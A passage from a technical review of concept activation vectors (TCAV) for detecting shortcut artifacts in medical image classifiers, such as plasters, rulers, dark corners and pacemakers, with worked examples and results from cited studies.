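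The nevus term turns the CAV further from $p$ the longer $q$ is relative to $p$. If $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long, a comparison set drawn from the whole collection turns the CAV 26° away from $p$. If $q$ is three times as long as $p$, the angle is 56°. The ratio of $q$'s length to $p$'s probably grows in layers closer to the output, where training has pushed the classes apart.

This error can produce a false alarm. Suppose one unit reacts to plasters and another to nevi, with $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 2)$, and the nevus score has the gradient $(0,\ 0.5)$ for every image, so the network doesn't use plasters. With comparison images from the whole collection, the CAV is $(1,\ 0.98)$ and the directional derivative is $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$. The derivative is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, and the analyst would report a shortcut that doesn't exist. If the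 comparison images are all nevi, the CAV is $(1, 0)$ and the derivative is zero.

Subtracting the CAV's component along the nevus direction $q$ removes the confound, but can also remove evidence of a real shortcut. A network that has learned to treat plasters as a sign of nevi may encode a plaster partly as a shift towards the nevus class. In that case, $p$ itself has a component along $q$, which the subtraction would also delete. Using only nevi for comparison removes the confound and leaves $p$ unchanged.

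### Why a linear classifier has the same problem

A linear classifier can also pick up the nevus direction, because every image in the artifact set shows a nevus.

How much weight the classifier gives to this evidence depends on how well it can detect the plaster itself. Take $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$, and let the comparison set be much larger than the artifact set and drawn from the whole collection. Let the noise in the two units be independent, with variance 0.1 in the nevus unit. The mixture of nevi and other lesions in the comparison set adds $0.51 \times 0.49 = 0.25$ to the variance of that unit, for a total of 0.35. The linear discriminant divides each unit's mean difference by its variance, so the nevus unit has a weight of $0.49 / 0.35 = 1.4$. The weight of the plaster unit is 1 divided by its noise variance:

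| Noise variance in the plaster unit | Discriminant's weights | Discriminant's angle to $p$ | Difference of means' angle to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $(10,\ 1.4)$ | 8° | 26° |
| 1 | $(1,\ 1.4)$ | 54° | 26° |

The classifier-based CAV is closer to the plaster direction than the difference of means is when the layer responds clearly to plasters, but further off when the response is noisy, because the classifier then relies mainly on the class. An analyst who doesn't know how clearly a layer encodes plasters can't tell which case applies. If both sets contain only nevi, the nevus unit no longer helps to separate them, and its weight falls to zero in this example. The tilt from correlated noise, described in the last section, can still occur.

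### Testing whether the CAV represents plasters

Anders and colleagues separate images with and without an artifact within a single class, so for the plasters they compared nevi with plasters to nevi without them. They fitted the CAV in a VGG16 network that classified 82% of held-out photographs correctly, then tested the vector by adding it to the activations of the training images. At a late layer, which they number 10, the average probability of "nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11.

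Anders and colleagues infer that the CAV encodes something specific to the nevus class. The test cannot establish more than this, because a CAV that pointed to nevi in general would also pass. They acknowledge this limitation when they use the same test on ImageNet, and they add another check. In this check, layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the CAV classifier's score instead of the class score, and the resulting heatmap shows which pixels support the presence of the concept.

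In heatmaps for three nevi with plasters, the area highlighted at layer 4 was diffuse and included part of a nevus. At layer 10, the heatmaps highlighted the plasters precisely, while the nevi were neutral or counted against the concept. This is better evidence that the layer 10 CAV represents plasters, but there are only three examples, all from the class used to fit the CAV.

### What matching by class leaves in place

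When both sets contain only nevi, $A - N$ is the direction of the plaster only if nevi with plasters are otherwise like nevi without them. The two groups could differ in source study, camera or patient age. Suppose 90% of the plaster photographs came from a study of children's moles, and the same study supplied 10% of the nevi without plasters. If $c$ is the average difference between photographs from that study and other nevus photographs, the difference of means is $p + 0.8\,c$. The vector $c$ could include the effects of the study's camera and lighting as well as any visual differences between children's and adults' moles. Matching by class does not remove this term, because all of these photographs show nevi.

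Anders and colleagues encountered this problem in two collections of ordinary photographs. In the Adience collection of faces, shirt collars are common among men and rare among women. They therefore compared men with collars to men without, so that all the images came from one class. The resulting CAV responded to collars and, more weakly, to uncovered ears, which apparently often appear with collars.

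Their other example is the ImageNet class "stole", a kind of shawl, where some pictures have rounded corners. All of these show the same person in the same blue stole. Suppressing the CAV at an early layer made the network rely less on the corners, while suppressing it at a later layer mainly reduced its reliance on the blue stole. The example images don't determine whether the CAV should represent the corners or the stole, and the result depends on what the chosen layer encodes most clearly.

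If the archive records the source, camera and age for each photograph, the analyst can choose comparison nevi with the same mix of these as the plaster photographs. In the hypothetical case above, nine out of ten comparison images would come from the children's study. Alternatively, the analyst can compute the difference of means within each source and average the results. Both methods need photographs with and without plasters from the same source. If every photograph in a study shows a plaster, the analyst cannot separate the plaster from the study using images from that archive. Neither method removes differences that nobody recorded.

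Matching by class means fitting the CAV only on nevi, so it represents what a plaster adds to the activation of a nevus. It may not transfer to a melanoma with a plaster beside it, which is the dangerous case. Anders and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied the collar CAV to photographs of women, where it located collars less precisely and, in one photograph, responded to the shape of long hair. They attribute this to fitting the CAV on only one class. Transfer is hard to test for plasters because the labels include no melanoma with a plaster.

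### When every image of a class has the artifact

Matching by class is possible for plasters because many nevi don't have one. If every image of a class has the artifact and no other image does, the comparison images that the analyst needs don't exist. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, created this situation in microscope images of skin tissue. They trained a network to distinguish tiles with intra-epidermal carcinoma, an early form of skin cancer, from tiles without cancer. Before training, they drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every cancer tile. These are the images available in each case:

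| | Plasters in ISIC 2019 | Red squares in tissue tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Affected class, with artifact | Nevi with plasters | Cancer with square |
| Affected class, without artifact | Nevi without plasters | None |
| Other images, with artifact | None labelled | None |
| Other images, without artifact | Other lesions | Healthy tissue without square |

For the red squares, contrasting whole tiles can only give $p + q$, the direction of the square plus the direction of cancer.

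The network reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the test tiles, which also had red squares on every cancer tile, so nobody could tell from the score that something was wrong. Sauter and colleagues examined the network with a method that generates concepts automatically. It cuts the tiles into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and fits a CAV to each group by contrasting it with random segments. One of the groups consisted of red squares, and its TCAV score for cancer was 1.0.

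The method could isolate the square because it compares pieces of tiles, and a piece that contains the square may contain little of the tissue that indicates the class. However, three other groups also had TCAV scores of 1.0 for cancer. The scores did not distinguish the square from the other concepts, so a person had to recognise that a red square isn't tissue.

Cutting tiles into segments doesn't help when the artifact covers the whole tile. In another experiment, Sauter and colleagues took melanoma tissue from one collection and other skin cancers from a second collection, without correcting for differences in staining and scanning. The network classified every test tile correctly. In a version of the task with harmonised colours, its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) was 94.3%, so the look of each collection probably made the task easier.

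The method found a single significant concept in the uncorrected images. Sauter and colleagues report that all of its segments came from the same collection and conclude that the method correctly identified the bias. But each class came from its own collection, so a valid concept found only in melanoma would also consist entirely of segments from one collection. They also observed that the concept did not depend on the shape or texture of the cells, which is more informative, although it is a visual judgement.

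### Cutting out the artifact and pasting it onto clean images

If the necessary images don't exist, researchers can make them. Pahde and colleagues describe how to locate an artifact with a CAV, cut it out and paste it onto clean images to measure how sensitive the model is to it. They credit the idea to their earlier paper, *Reveal to Revise* (2023).

To locate a plaster, they multiply the activation by the CAV, entry by entry, and trace the products back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. A threshold turns the resulting heatmap into a mask. If $z$ is the photograph with the plaster, moved so that the plaster is in the desired position, and $x$ is a clean photograph, the new image is

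$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,z$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 for pixels inside the mask, 0 for pixels outside it, and between the two along a soft edge. This formula adds an artifact to a clean image. Removing a real plaster is harder because, as Anders and colleagues point out for opaque watermarks, the image contains no information about what was underneath.

As with the timestamps in the last section, averaging $a(x') - a(x)$ over many pairs gives a direction for the pasted plaster that isn't mixed with the class or the source of the clean photographs. Pasting plasters onto melanomas also creates images of melanomas with plasters, which the labelled data lacks. If the average difference for melanomas points in a different direction from the one for nevi, a CAV fitted on nevi will not transfer well. The researchers can also skip the CAV and compare the melanoma scores of $x$ and $x'$ to test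 whether the classifier uses pasted plasters.

Anders and colleagues used this approach for several ImageNet artifacts, such as watermarks that they cut out by hand, but doubted that it would suit coloured plasters. Watermarks look nearly the same in every image, while plasters often vary too much for one pattern of pixels to be added to any photograph. In their plaster test, they therefore added the CAV to the activations instead. But this assumes that the CAV is correct, which is what a test on new images should establish. Pasting many different plasters in different positions would partly address their objection.

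The mask also comes from a CAV, so it needs checking too. If the CAV contains some of the nevus direction, the mask may include part of the nevus, and pasting that region onto a melanoma would add real evidence of a benign mole. A mask can also be too small. When Pahde and colleagues added a black circular frame to imitate the view through a microscope, the heatmaps highlighted only its border, so the masks missed most of the frame. For plasters, a person may need to correct the outline by hand.

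Even with a correct mask, pasting in a plaster can introduce new artifacts, such as an unnaturally sharp edge, a missing shadow, or lighting that doesn't match the surrounding skin. The plaster may also cover part of the lesion, and the class score then changes partly because the network has lost medical information. Pasted plasters should match the positions of real ones, which might usually lie near the edge of the photograph.

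Sauter and colleagues surrounded each image segment with plain grey before passing it through a network, and found that the network treated the segment's shape itself as a sign of cancer. The effect disappeared after they trained with random grey blocks in the images. That solution can't be used to test a finished classifier, because retraining would change it. A better control would be to paste plain skin with the same outline in the same place as the plaster. Subtracting the activation for that image from the activation for the image with the plaster would remove much of the effect of the edge.

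Pairs made by pasting avoid the source-study confound that comes with real plasters, but they introduce cut edges. If the direction from the pasted pairs has a high cosine similarity with a CAV fitted on real plasters and matched nevi, neither the confound nor the edges are likely to explain the agreement. If the similarity is low, the images with pasted skin can show whether the edges are responsible.

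## Rulers, dark corners and skin markings: artifacts that occur together

Plasters in ISIC 2019 correlate with a diagnosis, but artifacts can also correlate with each other. A dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier held against the skin, often leaves the corners of a photograph dark because its lens is round and the picture is rectangular. According to *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), the ISIC images come from many dermatoscopes and cameras, with lenses from 10 to 30 mm across. If a clinic whose dermatoscope leaves dark corners also puts a ruler in most of its photographs, images with rulers will tend to have dark corners too. A CAV for rulers may then respond to both.

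### Seventeen concepts for one classifier

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used CAVs for several artifacts at once in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*. They trained a ResNet50 network to tell melanomas from benign lesions, clustered its heatmaps with a variant of SpRAy and named the clusters by eye. They found five artifacts: dark corners, dark borders, rulers, dense hair and air pockets. The network often relied on dark corners, hair or air pockets when it predicted melanoma, and on rulers when it predicted a benign lesion. Dark borders influenced both predictions.

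Surgical ink did not form a cluster in these photographs. Yan and colleagues found it only in SynthDerm, a set of 2,600 computer-generated images in which ink appears only on melanomas. But *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ink among the most notable defects of ISIC 2019, so the clustering, which used a random subset of the images, may have missed it.

The training set could explain some of these findings. It combined all of ISIC 2020 with only the melanomas from ISIC 2019, 37,648 images in total. Every benign image therefore came from ISIC 2020, so any difference in equipment between the collections also helps to separate melanomas from benign lesions. Yan and colleagues report that dark corners are much more common among the melanomas, and this merger may be part of the reason.

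They then fitted 17 CAVs with a linear SVM, each from 70 images with the concept and 70 without it. Five CAVs were for the artifacts and 12 were for signs that dermatologists use in diagnosis, such as irregular streaks. The example images for these signs came from Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 images that experts labelled for a seven-point checklist. On test images, the linear classifiers were 100% accurate for every artifact and 62.5 to 77.5% accurate for the clinical signs. Dark corners are easier to recognise than irregular streaks, but the choice of comparison images may also have contributed to the difference in accuracy. The artifact images came from the ISIC collections, and Nicolson and colleagues note that it is unclear which images they were compared with. If the comparison images came from Derm7pt, a classifier could get every image right by telling the two collections apart.

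To correct the network, Yan and colleagues replaced its final layers with a small network that receives only an image's scores along the 17 CAVs. A user can then forbid a concept with a rule such as "never focus on rulers", and training penalises the derivative of the prediction with respect to that score. They tested this on ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 photographs in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class shows the same artifact, but the test images don't follow this rule. The accuracies are means over five runs, with the spread between runs:

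| Training images with the artifact | Original network | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas with dark corners | 60.9% ± 0.8 | 83.2% ± 2.5 |
| Benign lesions with dark borders | 72.1% ± 2.1 | 75.9% ± 1.4 |
| Benign lesions with rulers | 77.9% ± 6.3 | 80.4% ± 6.8 |
| Benign lesions with dense hair | 64.3% ± 2.1 | 74.9% ± 1.5 |
| Melanomas with air pockets | 60.6% ± 0.7 | 62.2% ± 0.6 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that dark corners may be the main artifact limiting accuracy. The improvement for dark corners is far larger than the spread between runs, while the improvement for rulers is well within that spread. Switching to concept scores without a rule hardly changed accuracy, so the improvement came from the rule.

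Forbidding a network to use one artifact's score can fail if the CAVs don't separate the artifacts. Suppose the CAV for dark corners is $(1,\ 0)$ and the CAV for rulers is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. If dark corners change an image's activation by $(1,\ 0)$, they also raise its ruler score by 0.6. A network that isn't allowed to use the dark-corner score can still detect dark corners through the ruler score.

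### Random comparison images and chosen ones

Nicolson and colleagues used this study as a test case for three properties that can make CAVs misleading. CAVs can be entangled, so that a CAV for one concept also responds to another. They can be spatially dependent, so that their response depends on where the concept is in the image. They can also be inconsistent between layers.

ConfDerm wasn't publicly available, so they trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019 and reached an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out images. They used the clinical labels in Derm7pt and labelled its dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand. For each concept, they took 70 example images, fitted 30 CAVs with different comparison images and computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not done.

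With random comparison images, the linear classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50 to 65% accurate. The likely reason, according to Nicolson's doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), is that random images work well when few of them show the concept, but these signs are common in Derm7pt. If half of the comparison images show a sign, even a perfect detector of that sign is only 75% accurate on a balanced test set.

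Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to comparison images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the sign in question. This raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75%, still below the 80 to 90% for the artifacts. The TCAV scores changed little and were still high for irregular and atypical signs, as a dermatologist would expect of a melanoma detector.

To check what the CAVs represented, the researchers computed a similarity matrix, which lists the mean cosine similarity between the CAVs for each pair of concepts. They expected signs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular streaks, to have dissimilar CAVs. With "absent" images for comparison, these pairs were often the most similar of all. Nicolson gives the values for one late layer:

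| Regular and irregular, or typical and atypical | Random comparison images | "Absent" comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |

These similarities are larger than they look, because even two CAVs for the same sign had a mean similarity of only 0.27 to 0.43 when they were fitted with different comparison images.

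Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposite signs became similar because they shared a comparison set. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the mean activation be $(0, 0, 0)$ for lesions without streaks, $(1, 1, 0)$ for regular streaks and $(1, 0, 1)$ for irregular ones. The first unit reacts to streaks of any kind and the other two to one kind each. If the comparison images have no streaks, the difference-of-means CAVs are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the comparison set contains equal numbers of all three kinds of lesion, the CAVs are

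$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3},\ -\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\ -\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

and the similarity is −0.5. The example images are the same in both cases.

A CAV for regular streaks fitted against "absent" images partly represents streaks in general. An analyst who wants to know what difference irregularity makes should compare irregular streaks with regular ones. The same applies to artifacts, so CAVs for purple ink and blue ink, each fitted against clean skin, will both contain a component for ink of any colour.

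Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. The random images gave low accuracy, and the "absent" images gave CAVs that apparently don't represent the signs they are named after. The TCAV scores hardly changed, so these problems weren't visible in them.

### Entanglement in a synthetic dataset

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by comparing scores. Let $v_1$ be the CAV for rulers, $a_2$ the activation of an image with dark corners and $a_0$ the activation of a comparison image. The ruler CAV is entangled with dark corners if, in general,

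$$v_1 \cdot a_2 > v_1 \cdot a_0$$

They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, to test for entanglement. Each image contains four objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The network has to recognise classes such as "striped triangles", and it was 99.98% accurate on held-out images from the standard version of the dataset. The class definitions determine which concepts an accurate network should need.

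The researchers made three versions of a simpler dataset that differed only in the association between red and triangles. When all combinations were equally likely, the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as CAVs fitted repeatedly for the same concept. In the second and third versions, triangle images also scored higher on the red CAV than random images did.

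Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. In the second version, red had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the definition. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it was unlikely to be using red. But every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. Images of striped red squares would test this. If they raise the network's score for "striped triangles", the network uses red and the TCAV score is not misleading.

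CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues think this is because the network encodes mutually exclusive colours in opposing directions, but the comparison set could also cause them. If $k$ colours are equally common and the network encodes them at right angles, with patterns of equal length, any two of their difference-of-means CAVs have a similarity of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The researchers did find weaker negative similarities in the version with six colours.

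### Two causes of similar vectors

The CAVs for rulers and dark corners can be similar because the example images often show both, or because the network encodes them in similar directions. A similarity matrix doesn't distinguish these causes. Take 1,000 photographs:

| | Dark corners | No dark corners |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 140 | 60 |
| No ruler | 160 | 640 |

Suppose the network encodes rulers as $p$ and dark corners as $q$, which are orthogonal vectors of equal length. Dark corners appear in 70% of the photographs with rulers and 20% of those without, so the set-composition formula used for the plasters gives $p + 0.5\,q$ as the CAV for rulers. For dark corners, it gives $q + 0.38\,p$. The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.74, although the network encodes the artifacts separately. They would have the same similarity if rulers and dark corners occurred independently but $p$ and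 $q$ themselves had a similarity of 0.74.

Photographs that show one artifact without the other can distinguish the two causes. The analyst refits the ruler CAV on the 60 photographs with only a ruler and a sample of those with neither artifact, then compares the ruler scores of the 160 photographs with only dark corners to those of clean photographs left out of the fit. If the scores are about the same, the original similarity came from the example images. If dark corners still raise the ruler score, the network probably encodes the artifacts in similar directions, although a third feature, such as the clinic, could also link them. The refit is necessary because the original CAV, $p + 0.5\,q$, gives dark corners a higher score than clean skin whichever cause is correct.

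The Elements experiment changed both possible causes at once. In the second version of the dataset, only triangles could be red, so the example images for red contained only red triangles. The CAVs could therefore have become similar even if the network encoded colour and shape separately. Refitting the red CAV for the same network with red squares and circles among the example images would test this.

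For skin photographs, *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses labels for seven types of artifact, including dark corners, rulers, ink and patches. These labels cover ISIC 2018 and Derm7pt, so an analyst could use them to find images with only one artifact. If there are too few such images, the analyst can easily add dark corners by superimposing them on images, as *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* proposes. This also gives pairs of images that differ only in the corners.

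*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises choosing all the example images from one class. This keeps the CAV from encoding the diagnosis, but it doesn't stop rulers and dark corners from occurring together within that class. Another option is the training penalty introduced in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), which pushes CAVs towards right angles with each other, but it could misrepresent a network that encodes the artifacts in similar directions.

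The similarity matrices for the melanoma detector cover ten clinical signs but no artifacts, so they don't show whether its CAVs for rulers and dark corners are entangled.

### Position as part of the concept

A CAV for dark corners should depend on position as well as darkness, because a dark mole in the middle of the photograph is not an artifact. A CAV for rulers, by contrast, should usually respond to a ruler anywhere in the image. Nicolson and colleagues define spatial dependence using two sets of images that show the same concept in different places. If $a_{\text{top}}$ and $a_{\text{bottom}}$ are activations from the two sets, the CAV $v$ is spatially dependent when $v \cdot a_{\text{top}}$ and $v \cdot a_{\text{bottom}}$ differ systematically.

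Their check is a map of the vector. Suppose a layer computes $D$ values at each position $(i, j)$ on a grid. The CAV then has $D$ entries for each position, and their combined size is the spatial norm:

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{ijd}^2}$$

A position contributes almost nothing to the directional derivative where the norm is close to zero. The average of the entries would be a worse measure, because entries of 3 and −3 average to zero but can both have a large effect. Maps from single fits can also be misleading. For stripes in ImageNet photographs, each fit gave a different uneven map, but the average over many fits was uniform.

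In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles on the left, but the scores for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network therefore responded differently to the same concept in different places.

In the melanoma detector, the maps for clinical signs were strongest in the centre, where the lesion usually is. In earlier layers, the map for dark corners was strongest in the corners, but the map for dark borders was strong only at the top. The researchers refitted the CAVs after randomly flipping the example images so that dark borders were equally common at the top and bottom. Accuracy improved, but the map changed only a little, so the researchers infer that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically.

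### Pooling over positions

Pooling reduces each unit's values across the grid to one number, usually the maximum or the mean. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) averages a difference-of-means CAV over all positions after fitting it, so that it doesn't depend on where the concept appears. Averaging the activations first would give the same vector, since both steps are linear.

Consider a unit that reacts to darkness at each position on a 3 × 3 grid. One photograph has four dark corners and the other has a dark mole in the centre:

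| | Dark corners | Dark mole |
|---|---|---|
| Without pooling | 1 at each corner, 0 elsewhere | 1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Both photographs have the same maximum. Their means differ only because the dark areas differ in size, and a mole that filled four positions would also give a mean of 0.44. If the CAV relies on this unit, its artifact score can be high for dark moles as well as dark corners, and removing the CAV from the model could remove evidence about the lesion.

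For rulers, pooling is more often useful. Without it, the CAV has to represent a ruler separately at every position, and 70 example images may not include rulers along every edge. Pooling also leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 produce 2,048 values at each of 49 positions, so pooling reduces the CAV from 100,352 entries to 2,048.

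Pooling over the whole image doesn't always remove all information about position. Nicolson points out that padding and local pooling earlier in the network can make its response depend on location. Padding adds artificial values, usually zeros, around the edge, so a unit near the edge receives different input from one in the centre. If a unit reacts only to darkness at the edge, its output would still indicate after pooling that the darkness was there.

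The *Reproducibility study* leaves the choice between maximum and mean to experiments. The test images for dark corners should include dark moles without dark corners, since a CAV that does not distinguish the two could still be accurate on other photographs.

### The same artifact in different layers

Yan and colleagues used CAVs from a single layer, so their results don't show whether another layer would give the same answer. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ at an earlier layer into the activation at a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ from these layers consistent if

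$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$. In other words, adding the artifact at the earlier layer should have the same effect as adding it at the later one.

A common type of unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, shows why this usually fails. If the artifact adds 2 to the input, the output rises by 2 when the input was 1, by 1 when it was −1, and not at all when it was −5. No single entry in $v_2$ can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold for every activation only if $f$ is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats each time $v_1$ is added. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

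They also measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The distance was above zero even when they optimised $v_2$ to minimise it. It was larger for ordinary CAVs and larger still for random ones. CAVs for stripes in different layers therefore have something in common but don't have the same effect on the network.

This can reverse the sign of a result. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the TCAV scores suggested that a cross raised the class score in one layer and lowered it in the next, although the linear classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. To see how often layers disagree, the researchers calculated

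$$\left|\,2 \times (\text{share of layers with a TCAV score above the random level}) - 1\,\right|$$

for each concept and class. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. If six of eight layers are above the random level, it is 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet concepts and classes, but 23% and 14% of the values, respectively, were 0.5 or lower.

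In one layer of the melanoma detector, the TCAV score suggested that rulers made a melanoma prediction more likely, and in a later layer it suggested the opposite. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result. Nicolson and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. This doesn't contradict the large effect in the part of ConfDerm where every melanoma in the training set has dark corners.

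Nicolson and colleagues think CAVs can be used despite these properties. They consider the artifact CAVs suitable for the melanoma detector because their accuracy was high and the maps for dark corners and borders showed the expected dependence on position. They also consider spatial dependence useful, because CAVs for different positions can show whether a network's response to a concept depends on location. They recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, checking similarities between related concepts and mapping the spatial norms. Almost none of the papers they reviewed that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision had checked for any of the three properties, and the few exceptions had only compared layers.

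## Pacemakers in chest radiographs: an artifact that carries medical information

A plaster has no medical connection with the mole beside it, but a pacemaker is a sign that the patient has had heart trouble. The device corrects the heart's rhythm and does not itself show that the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly), which radiologists judge from the heart's outline. However, pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease, and Pahde and colleagues note that in CheXpert the devices appear more often in radiographs with cardiomegaly.

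A chest drain is more closely connected with the diagnosis than a pacemaker is. Doctors insert this tube to let air out of the chest when a lung has collapsed (a pneumothorax), so it usually appears after someone has recognised the disease. A pacemaker may have been in place for years before the radiograph.

### Whether a classifier may use a device

Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, wanted to find collapsed lungs that doctors had missed. Those patients are unlikely to have a drain, so a classifier that relies on drains would fail where it is most needed. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model had to tell normal from abnormal CheXpert radiographs. One of its top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The paper calls this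 an obvious shortcut, because the wires are a clue that a doctor already suspected illness.

The argument for letting a classifier use devices is that they are evidence about the patient. If 30% of patients with a pacemaker have an enlarged heart and 10% of patients without one do, a classifier that ignores the device will underestimate the risk in the first group and overestimate it in the second. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain that ordinary training tends to match the predictions to the disease rate in each group. They regard this as the source of the shortcut, since the rates in the training data may not hold elsewhere.

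The strength of the link in the training data can matter a great deal. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, trained three networks to detect cardiomegaly, each with a different share of pacemakers among the ill patients. They then used an image generator to remove pacemakers from test radiographs and measured how much the mean confidence in cardiomegaly changed:

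| Ill training images with a pacemaker | AUROC on similar test data | AUROC on balanced test data | Change in confidence without the pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.58 is not enough to identify the pacemaker as the cause. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers often occurred with text markers on the radiograph, either could be the shortcut. The edited images are better evidence because the changes are mostly in the area of the pacemaker.

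For drains, researchers often compare a classifier's performance in patients with and without them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, another public chest radiograph dataset, when images with drains were left out. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on radiographs and medical text. This small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut, because each AUROC compares only images with the same drain label. A classifier could add a fixed amount to the score of every image with a drain without changing either AUROC.

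Comparing the subgroups can reveal that fixed amount. Kina and Petersen trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 for distinguishing ill patients with drains from healthy patients without them. The AUROC was only 0.23 for distinguishing ill patients without drains from healthy patients with them, so the network usually gave the healthy patient the higher score.

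Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if both groups had the same disease rate. If the original rate in a group is $\pi_g$ and the common rate is $\pi^*$, a score $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,\pi^*/\pi_g}{r\,\pi^*/\pi_g + (1-r)\,(1-\pi^*)/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without are ill, and scores are recalibrated to a common rate of 50%. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain falls to 0.50, while a score of 0.50 for a patient without one rises to 0.75, which reverses their order. In the experiment, recalibration brought the AUROC to 0.73 in both comparisons, so the network still encoded evidence of the disease itself. The test used only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

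Whether a device is acceptable evidence therefore depends on how the classifier's output will be used. A pacemaker could reasonably contribute to an estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease, but not to a measurement of heart size. A chest drain is little help in finding a pneumothorax that nobody has noticed. CheXpert also has a label for support devices, and for that label the pacemaker is the finding. For such cases, Pahde and colleagues suggest a variant of the artifact score that uses each unit's contribution to a particular class instead of its activation, so an artifact for one class can be valid evidence for another.

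### Detecting pacemakers layer by layer

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde and colleagues used 28,878 CheXpert radiographs with pacemaker labels from Weng and colleagues. To detect cardiomegaly, they trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then fitted classifier-based CAVs with an SVM and ranked unseen test images by artifact score.

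The researchers did the same for five other artifacts. The plasters, rulers and black microscope frames are in skin photographs from ISIC 2019. The timestamps are in HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, and the brightness shift is in CheXpert. The frames, timestamps and brightness shift are controlled artifacts. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the average precision:

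| Layer | Pacemaker | Plaster | Brightness | Ruler | Timestamp | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.89 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.91 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
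| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
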